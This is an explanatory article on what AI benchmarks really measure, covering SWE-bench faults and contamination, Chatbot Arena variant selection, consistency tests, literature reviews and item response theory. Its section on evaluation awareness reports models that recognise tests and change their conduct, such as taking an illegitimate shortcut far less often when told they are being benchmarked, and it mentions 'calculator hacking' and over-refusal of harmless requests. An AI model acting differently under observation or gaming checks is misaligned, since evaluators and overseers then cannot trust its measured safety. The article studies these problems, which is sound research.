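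The 59.4% covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which a strong model often failed and where faults should be most common. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the full 500, and this is a minimum because the other 362 weren't part of the audit. It is still well above the 5–10% earlier estimated by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

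If none of the 82 tasks were solvable, the maximum score would be 83.6%, and a score of 80.9% would be nearly perfect. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. For one of these tasks, the tests require a new parameter, "edit_only", that the report doesn't specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had probably been added around version 4.1 of the software, which the model could have learned only from training on later material.

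OpenAI then looked for contamination more widely. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original repair or exact details of the report for some tasks. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the correct repair and could have revealed it in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the worst cases for leaks and reviewed its published examples by hand.

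This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI's claim that higher scores "increasingly" reflect exposure to the benchmark, because the published audit doesn't estimate how many points the exposure was worth. Measuring that would require comparable tasks that no model could have seen, like those Zhang and colleagues wrote for arithmetic. Unfair tests also lower the score while memory of the tasks raises it, so a score of 80% could be too high or too low.

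### The replacement fails too

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. When OpenAI checked for contamination, no model could reproduce a complete repair from the benchmark. The best score on the 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the new benchmark and withdraws the recommendation. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks for closer examination. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

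Models can pass some of the tasks judged broken. The best model's score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks. Even if it solved all 531 tasks that the agents' review did not judge broken, it must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the review did. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105 of 249. Some broken tasks have tests so lenient that an incomplete repair passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in only 4.1%. In other tasks, a model may have guessed or remembered the unstated detail. Simply subtracting 30 points from the score, or adding them, would therefore not correct it.

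Both benchmarks judged every repair with tests that programmers had written to check one particular repair. Engineers reviewed the tasks in 2024, but this didn't remove the problem. OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write new tasks specifically for evaluation. That would also help with contamination, at least until the tasks leak, but it costs much more than collecting old repairs from the internet.

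### Asking the people who maintain the software

An auditor can also keep the models' answers and replace the grader. For a comparison published in March 2026, four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 repairs by five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The repairs were for three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified, and the maintainers were not told who or what had written each one. The repairs in the main analysis had passed the automatic tests.

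Maintainers are also inconsistent graders, so the researchers mixed in 47 repairs by human programmers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. The researchers treated 68% as the maximum and divided each model's acceptance rate by it, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate received an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the automatic ones, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that had passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs had untidy code or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke something else or didn't fix the fault.

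One audit found the tests too strict and another found them too lenient because they looked at different tasks and different faults. OpenAI examined the tasks that a strong model kept failing. The maintainers mostly examined repairs that had passed, and in a small extra sample of failed repairs they found a wrongly rejected one for only one of 27 tasks. The maintainers also judged whether a project would want to keep the code, while the automatic tests are meant to measure whether it works. Working code may be enough for a company that wants a quick repair to a program it will soon discard.

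The comparison overstates the models' weakness in one respect, because they had a single attempt, while a human programmer whose repair is rejected reads the comments and tries again. The models are also more than a year old. The researchers found some sign that the maintainers' scores were improving more slowly than the automatic ones, by about 10 points a year. But this difference could not be distinguished from noise when they counted only models that had been the best at their release, so there is no good reason yet to expect the gap to keep widening.

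### Twenty-seven private entries

Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on pairs of replies, avoids some of these problems. Its users bring new questions every day, so models have no fixed answer key to memorise. It ranks models by a rating in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

Developers could test unreleased models on the site privately and then choose which to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), whose lead authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that competed on the leaderboard, identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. It also estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all the data from the site and OpenAI 20.4%, far more than other developers received.

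Publishing only the best score from many variants tends to overstate that variant's quality, an effect called the optimizer's curse. The size of the effect depends on whether the variants really differ. After 3,000 votes, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points. If all 27 variants were equally good, the highest rating would be about 13 points too high, equivalent to winning 52% of votes instead of 50%. That could change a model's rank where ratings are close together, but would matter little elsewhere. As a check, the study entered two identical copies of one model, and their ratings finished 17 points apart.

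The study's simulation gave a much larger effect, about 100 points for ten variants. The best of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires the variants' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65. Noise in the votes can't produce that much variation, so most of the simulated gain must come from real differences in how much voters like the variants. The developer who releases the top-rated variant is therefore releasing a chatbot that voters do prefer.

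The site's operators replied with a similar objection. They said that the simulation treated real differences in quality as luck, and that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked. They seem to be right on the first point. The second is a weaker defence, because a small laboratory can't afford to build 27 variants.

Voters' preferences are also a proxy, and selecting among model variants can make that proxy less reliable even when every vote is accurate. Llama 4 is the clearest case. Meta published the rating of a version it had adjusted for conversation, which came second on the leaderboard. When the site later tested the version Meta had released to the public, it came 32nd. The site changed only the model and kept the same graders, so the drop measures the gap between the advertised version and the public one. The site's operators said that Meta should have made the difference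 clearer.

Training on data from Arena can also raise a model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* trained one model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of questions taken from Arena. The model won 23.5% of comparisons with no Arena data in the mixture and 49.9% with 70% Arena data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not improve. Arena's operators correctly pointed out that an AI judge grades ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened to a rating based on human votes. But Arena data contains the kinds of questions people ask there and the kinds of answers they like, so training on it would probably affect their votes too.

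### Right once or right every time

A benchmark score is normally an average over single attempts. Someone who wants to leave a model to process invoices overnight cares more about how often it makes mistakes on easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built *Humanity's First Exam* to measure that.

The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The original question in each family had to be easy to explain and easy for ordinary people, and a mistake on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts.

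The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt. Given several attempts, they solved at least one variant in every family of questions. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated attempts and the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. For the weakest model, the gap between succeeding sometimes and succeeding consistently was 80 points.

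Much of the fall for the top models follows from arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴ = 89% of the time and sixteen in a row only 61% of the time. The fall therefore doesn't mean the models are worse than their first scores implied, but those scores measure success on a single attempt, and many users need a model to succeed every time. For a 20-step task with no chance to check the work between steps, the estimated success rate is the single-attempt score raised to the twentieth power, which for 97% gives 54%. This estimate also assumes independent errors, which may not hold in practice.

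In this exam, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. The headline consistency figure could therefore be too low for a company that processes only text, and is probably too high for one that reads photographs of meters.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models had failed, which limits what the percentages mean. The exam is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be, so 85.8% does not estimate how reliable these systems are in everyday use. The selection may also be slightly unfair to some models. Two of the five filter models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so a model from another family with different weaknesses would start with a small advantage. Requiring four variants of each question reduces this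 advantage, since a question that one model failed by bad luck brings in three others that it may find easy.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluators of AI systems worry that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, which they call evaluation awareness. This has little effect on most tests of programming or mathematics, because recognising a test is unlikely to help a model solve a problem. It can affect tests of conduct more. These count how often a model misbehaves when it has the opportunity, for example by taking a forbidden shortcut or ignoring a warning.

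Models now commonly recognize when they are being tested, including models from companies outside the US. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, describes Chinese models that went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on pre-release tests, reports more generally that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

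A model can notice a test without acting on it. In its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic counts only cases in which the awareness appeared to influence a real choice. To find them, an AI investigator examines the model's internal activity during a simulated conversation, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness was connected to something the model did. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's conversations reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't say how the awareness affected the model's choices. The objection is justified, because the direction of the effect matters more than the count. The audit makes the model look too safe if it was more careful when it suspected a test,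 and too dangerous if it went along with a scenario that it took for fiction.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the news site Forkast, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in such a test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have detected fewer tests, or it may have detected just as many but mentioned fewer.

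Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is a source of bias. It can distort a comparison between two models if one is better at spotting tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. The obvious way to estimate the effect is to run the same test with and without a sign that it is a test.

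*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher peralice, reports a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that offered an illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 7% of runs when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, and in 34% without that sentence. The previous version, Fable 5.1, took it in 53% and 57% of runs respectively. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. Both conditions were also tests, so the 34% does not measure what the model does for customers. Still, the drop from 34% to 7% is large, and an evaluator who saw only the 7% would have badly misjudged the model on this task.

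OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared six models in safety tests and in comparable moments of real use, where an agent had met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what the restaurant analogy predicts. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for made a large one. Success rose when the stated purpose was correct and fell when it was wrong. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

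What the models knew about the test could explain why the two findings differ. peralice's sentence mentioned a benchmark that measures behaviour, so a model that reads it has good reason to think its conduct is being graded. A model that knows only that it is being tested might conclude that it should finish the task no matter what, and ignore a warning it would have respected when working for a real customer. The models also came from different companies, so their training could also explain the difference. Either way, knowing that a model is aware of being tested is not enough to predict how its score will be wrong.

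An alternative is to remove the signs that a model is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Models tested this way appeared to suspect a test about as rarely as in real use, and far less often than in traditional tests.

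OpenAI later released the models, so the researchers could check the forecasts against what happened. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. When the rate of prohibited content or misconduct changed by at least half from an earlier model, replaying conversations usually predicted the direction of the change correctly. In the 13 cases that could be compared with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, replaying was right in 12 and the difficult prompts in 7. Across three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

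That correlation somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, since some kinds of misbehaviour are hundreds of times more common than others and almost any sensible forecast would get the broad order right. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor was about as accurate overall. Replaying did better on the categories whose rates changed, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about before a release. Its worst error was on a form of cheating that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, where the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which better engineering could reduce.

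Replayed conversations are a poor way to study dangers too rare to appear in them, so they can't replace tests that deliberately strain a model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. Only the developer has the private conversations, but Williams and colleagues also tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats. The forecasts were weaker but still informative, so an outside auditor could run a rough version of the same check.

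## Reviews and statistical analyses of what AI benchmarks measure

Researchers have to look across many benchmarks to learn how common faults are, because rerunning a modified version of one benchmark can reveal faults only in that benchmark. Some conduct a systematic review, which collects every paper that meets fixed criteria and records the same facts about each. Others statistically analyze many models' answers to individual questions to find which questions the same models tend to get right.

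### What 445 benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened those for relevance and kept 522, of which 29 expert reviewers accepted 445. One reviewer per paper then answered questions about the property the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the authors' claims.

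| What the paper does | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines the property | 78.2% |
| Gives a definition that is widely agreed | About 41% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Less than 10% |
| Chooses questions only because they are easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Chooses some of its questions that way | A further 27.0% |
| Compares results with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
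| Presents evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

Building a benchmark from easily obtained questions can make its results misleading in ways that are hard to foresee. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A benchmark of AIME problems therefore provides little evidence of how well a model handles awkward numbers.

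Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and try them out on GSM8K, the set of school arithmetic problems.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K compares |
|---|---|
| Define the property | Its creators defined both the reasoning and the problems, but did not separate reading comprehension from logic |
| Measure only that property | Slips in arithmetic can cost marks, although the creators gave their own model a calculator |
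| Choose representative questions | The problems are varied and people checked them, but there are no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The creators wrote new problems, so this does not arise |
| Prepare for contamination | The creators kept no questions back, and models have scored lower on new ones |
| Compare models statistically | The creators reported the variation across several runs |
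| Analyse the errors | They did not do this |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | They compared it with earlier sets of problems, but did not explain how school arithmetic relates to reasoning in general |

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are less satisfied with its scores as a measure of logical reasoning.

### What reviewers cannot see

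The reviewers coded what papers report, not whether the scores are misleading. SWE-bench Verified would have done well on several of these questions, yet OpenAI later found many of its tasks faulty. Conversely, a paper that reports no statistical test may describe a 30-point lead that no test would overturn. The 16% figure is therefore evidence of careless practice, but not evidence that the other 84% of papers ranked their models wrongly.

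The codes are also noisy. Two reviewers independently coded a random sample of 46 papers, and their average agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.524. On a yes-or-no question, that corresponds to agreeing about 76% of the time. Two reviewers would agree that often if each misjudged 14% of papers, at the same rate whether the right answer was yes or no. If 3% of papers truly had some feature, these reviewers would report 16%. The actual reviewers were probably more accurate than this on concrete questions, such as whether a paper used a statistical test. On vaguer questions, such as whether a definition is contested, the percentages are best treated as rough estimates.

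The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper, and its reviewers could not restore any article that GPT-4o mini had wrongly rejected.

A later review, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), found similar weaknesses in safety tests. Of the 210 benchmarks it examined, 81% test only for risks that their designers had specified in advance, and only 38% base their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or social standard. Yu and colleagues describe safety scores as proxies of proxies, because designers first turn safety into a set of prompts and then turn the replies into a number. They, too, advise readers to treat their counts as indicative.

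They also found that 79% of the benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, which ignore how often a situation arises. In one of their examples, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of test requests about self-harm and 4.9% of those involving hate or toxicity. Requests involving hate or toxicity were also almost three times as common in a public collection of chats. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the requests are gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request per 100,000 and about 7 for hate or toxicity, so a twofold difference on the test becomes a sixfold difference in use. The model is old and the collection may not be typical, but any developer with usage records could do the same calculation.

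### From a symptom to a Goodhart effect

Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on AI evaluation and safety, that the signs of trouble found in benchmarks can't all be attributed to Goodhart's law without further evidence. They cite an analysis of 60 benchmarks in which 29 were highly saturated, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together to tell the models apart well. Saturation could mean that developers have trained for the test or that the models have become good at the task. Distinguishing these explanations requires a second measure of the same property that doesn't reuse the benchmark's questions or AI judge.

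Ulurmak and Kurban distinguish four levels of evidence. The first and lowest is a symptom, such as scores that bunch together or change with the wording of the prompt. The second is an association between the symptom and repeated selection by that score. The third is an experiment that changes the optimisation pressure, or some other suspected cause, and observes both the proxy and the property. The fourth is an account of the mechanism that survives tests of rival explanations. Only the third and fourth levels justify saying that pressure caused the proxy and the property to diverge. By this standard, the slow rise in SWE-bench Verified scores belongs to the first level, and the experiments by Gao and colleagues, who varied the optimisation and tracked a second score, belong to the third. Ulurmak and Kurban place their own comparison of ten models mainly on the first two levels.

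The standard is sensible for scientists but stricter than a buyer needs. A hospital that learns that a chatbot's score is unrelated to its safety should stop relying on the score, whatever the cause, although whoever repairs the test will need to know the cause.

### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

Statistical analysis of individual answers can show whether a benchmark's questions appear to measure one thing. The usual tool is item response theory, which psychologists developed as an alternative to classical test theory. It models the chance that a particular test-taker answers a particular question, or item, correctly, rather than starting from a total score.

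In its common form, each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

This is the logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The discrimination sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. Ability has no natural unit, so analysts usually set its average to 0 and standard deviation to 1.

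| Question | Weaker chatbot (θ = −1) | Stronger chatbot (θ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium difficulty, low discrimination (b = 0, a = 1) | 27% | 73% |
| Medium difficulty, high discrimination (b = 0, a = 2) | 12% | 88% |
| Hard, high discrimination (b = 2, a = 2) | 0.2% | 12% |

A program estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty and discrimination by searching for the values that best fit a table of which models passed which questions.

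*Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, points out that "ability" here differs from accuracy. Two chatbots that each answer 300 of 500 questions correctly can receive different ability scores, because the formula gives more credit for correct answers to questions with high discrimination.

Item response theory also shows which questions are worth asking. The information a question provides about ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the model's chance of passing. This is greatest when the model has an even chance of passing. Such a question provides about five times as much information as an equally discriminating one that the model has a 95% chance of passing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, chose each question according to the model's earlier answers and could estimate its score on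 several safety benchmarks from about ten questions, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. However, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) found that estimates based on item response theory could reverse as many as 12% of the comparisons between pairs of models. Even a short test that reproduced the long test's score exactly would also reproduce any bias in it.

Item response theory can help find faulty questions too. If strong models fail a question more often than weak ones, the answer key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used 114 models' answers to look for wrong answer keys among 20,986 multiple-choice questions.

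### When a test measures two abilities

If a benchmark measures one ability and every question has a positive discrimination, the stronger of two chatbots has the better chance on every question. If it fails more contextual requests than direct ones, the contextual ones may just be harder. The sign of a second ability is that each chatbot does better than the other on some kinds of question.

Multidimensional item response theory allows for this by giving each model several abilities. With two, the chance of passing becomes

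P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[a₁(θ₁ − b₁) + a₂(θ₂ − b₂)])).

Suppose both discriminations are 1 and both difficulties are 0. A chatbot with abilities of 2 and 0 then has the same 88% chance of passing as one with abilities of 0 and 2. The abilities are compensatory, meaning more of one can make up for less of the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person by face or by voice. An average score on such questions cannot show which ability a chatbot has.

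In *BenchMIRT*, published in September 2026, the research institute Ai2 applied this model to 100 language models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. Six of the benchmarks were meant to test general reasoning and ten to test safety, but the researchers did not give the program this information. The paper reports that two main dimensions emerged each time they repeated the analysis, and that these matched safety and general reasoning.

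Most benchmarks matched their intended dimension, but two of the safety tests were more closely associated with reasoning. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes. One question concerns a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber, and a model with no prejudice about age can still get it wrong by losing track of who did what. The cause of a wrong answer matters to developers because better reasoning would fix that confusion but not prejudice.

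The other test, WMDP, covers knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer. In the version Ai2 used, a model scores well if it refuses to provide the knowledge or doesn't have it, so models with stronger reasoning tended to score worse. An evaluator may want to reward both, since a model without the knowledge is less useful to someone planning an attack. But a developer could raise the score by removing knowledge from the model, and the higher score would not show that the model had learned to refuse.

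WildJailbreak includes disguised harmful requests, which mostly measured safety. It also includes harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse, and these were more closely associated with reasoning. Ai2 does not call these benchmarks flawed, but the mixture becomes a problem when someone reads the average score as a measure of safety alone.

### Is refusing harmful requests one property?

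"Safety" is a broad word, and safety tests measure several things. A tendency to refuse harmful requests seems more likely to be a single property. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, looked for it in HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that averages five sets of questions. Four of the five sets might measure this tendency, but models passed 92% to 94% of the questions in three of them, which leaves little to analyse. The pass rate on the fourth, HarmBench, was 67%.

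The audit covered 81 models and 398 questions. Of the questions, 199 were direct harmful requests, 99 placed the request in a longer context, and 100 asked for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. Two AI judges had scored each reply on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a reply as a pass only if both gave it the top score. AIMS's *HarmBench*, a page from Stanford's AI measurement group, notes that the original benchmark also disguised its requests with 16 attack methods and used a different judge. The audit's results therefore apply to the leaderboard's version of the benchmark.

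To test whether one ability was enough, the researchers hid a fifth of the results, fitted several models to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this with five different splits. The table shows their measure of error converted into the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model assigned to the hidden results.

| Statistical model | Typical probability given to the actual result |
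|---|---|
| Best model with one ability | 72% |
| Three abilities: direct, contextual and copyright | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one for each subject | 77% |

The model with three abilities beat the best one-ability model in all five splits. Its abilities for direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, but the copyright ability correlated with these at only 0.45 and 0.60. A plausible reason is that a language model that never memorised a song can't recite it, so it passes whether or not it would have refused. Ai2 likewise found that the copyright questions were much less related to safety than the rest of HarmBench.

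When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright questions, two abilities still predicted better than one in every split, but the typical probability rose only from about 75% to 76%. Most of the evidence against a single property therefore comes from the copyright questions, which make up a quarter of the benchmark. Without them, the score could serve as a rough measure of refusal, though Stewart and colleagues recommend keeping the behaviours separate.

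They also tested whether it mattered who had built a model. If HarmBench measures only refusal, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability should have the same chance of passing any given question. When their chances differ, psychologists call it "differential item functioning".

Suppose a test has 300 dangerous requests and 100 requests for lyrics. Model A refuses 240 of the dangerous requests and 40 of the lyrics requests, while model B refuses 200 and 80. Both score 280, but A does better on the dangerous requests and B does better on the lyrics requests. If one company's models resemble A and another's resemble B, many questions will appear to favour one company over the other. This apparent bias disappears when the models being compared refuse equally often within each type of request.

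The audit found something close to this. When models were matched on overall ability, 13 of the 398 questions favoured one company's models by more than chance would explain, but only one did when models were matched separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests. The narrower matching could also have hidden real differences between the companies, because it estimates ability from the same questions it is testing. The groups were also small, with 21 models from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic, and models from the same company are far from independent. The evidence from predicting hidden results is stronger than the evidence from these comparisons.

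### A factor is not yet a property

Stewart and colleagues start from Borsboom's view that a test can measure a property only if that property exists. Finding several dimensions is evidence against a single property behind the score, but finding one would not have proved that the property exists. For example, shoe size, vocabulary and arithmetic skill all rise together among children aged 5 to 15, so a statistical analysis would find a strong common factor, which is mostly age.

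Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor in a collection of benchmark scores appeared to reflect the models' size, because larger language models do better at almost everything. Accounting for size in the analysis removed that factor and gave better predictions on new benchmarks.

The factors also depend on which tests are included. Ai2 combined reasoning and safety tests and found one factor for reasoning and one for safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks and found three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. A single factor explained 47% of the variance between models, and the three together explained 77%. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on a test of whether they answer harmless requests, with a correlation of about −0.7.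 A model can therefore improve on one by getting worse at the other, which is a concern for anyone who averages such tests.

The names of the factors are less well supported, because the factors may partly reflect how the replies were graded. All four benchmarks in the refusal factor used a language model as the judge. The two in the contextual harm factor were the only ones scored by searching replies for set phrases, and one of them, AdvBench, is an ordinary test of whether models refuse harmful requests. Regrading all the replies with one judge would help show whether the grading method affected the factors.

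Small samples add to the uncertainty. Psychologists often have thousands of test-takers, while AI researchers may have a hundred models and thousands of questions. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted AdvBench separately to two halves of their models, the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Assuming in advance that extreme values are unlikely raised this to 68%. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions and found that the methods fast enough for large benchmarks can give unreliable rankings and question estimates when there are few models or their abilities are unevenly spread.

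The standard formulas also assume that, once a model's ability is known, its chance of passing one question does not depend on whether it passed another. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found evidence against this in results from more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard. Results on questions about the same passage are probably linked in this way, and analysts who ignore the link can mistake the effect of a shared passage for a shared ability.

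### The assumptions behind a capability

If neither a score nor a factor proves that a model has some capability, the claim needs further support, which Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* must come from a set of assumptions. A measurement and assumptions together imply an inference, and stronger inferences generally need more assumptions. Their five kinds of validity apply to the medical chatbot that scored 90% roughly as follows.

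| Inference from the 90% | Further assumptions | Kind of validity |
|---|---|---|
| It would score about 90% on more questions like these | The questions are a large random sample, and nobody used them to build the chatbot | Internal |
| It would do as well on other tests of medical safety | Its performance holds up with other questions and scoring rules | External |
| It gives safe medical advice | The questions and the marking represent the whole task | Content |
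| A hospital would benefit from using it | The score weighs mistakes as the hospital would, under similar conditions | Consequential |
| No chatbot could do much better | Developers have tried varied enough methods and used all the relevant information | Auxiliary |

The last row comes from a competition in which 160 teams tried to predict how American teenagers' lives would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for school grades was 0.19. Some researchers wondered whether lives are unpredictable, but Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that the data covered only 4,242 families and left out important factors. In later interviews, researchers learned that one child with unexpectedly good grades had strong support from people outside the immediate family, which the survey had not recorded.

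Freiesleben and Zezulka also want benchmarks checked against related and unrelated measures, as Cronbach and Meehl proposed, before anyone infers that a language model has a capability such as moral reasoning. For example, BBQ's association with general reasoning would count against treating it as a measure of bias alone. Freiesleben and Zezulka think benchmarks work best for specific, well-defined problems and become riskier as the property becomes more complicated.

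Their formula can't by itself separate good inferences from bad ones, since any conclusion follows if the assumptions are strong enough. It is useful because it makes people write down their assumptions, so others can check them. People still have to judge how much evidence is enough.

### Ranking with a mixed score

ImageNet counted an answer as correct if any of a model's five guesses matched the label. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model could guess the right breed, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan and still get full marks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet's error rates are a poor guide to image classification in general. Like Hardt, however, they find that its rankings were good enough for engineers comparing methods.

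Stewart and colleagues similarly concede that a score combining several behaviours can still rank overall safety, which is enough for some purposes. In the same way, a price index can be a useful weighted average even if bread and rent share no single underlying property.

The comparison also shows that a mixed score needs defensible weights. If one chatbot is at least as good as another on every component and better on some, it ranks higher with any positive weights. Otherwise the ranking depends on the weights, as it does for models A and B. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench because its creators wrote 100 of them, which is no evidence that they account for a quarter of the harm. HELM Safety publishes the result for each question, so a buyer who cares more about weapons than about song lyrics can recalculate the ranking.
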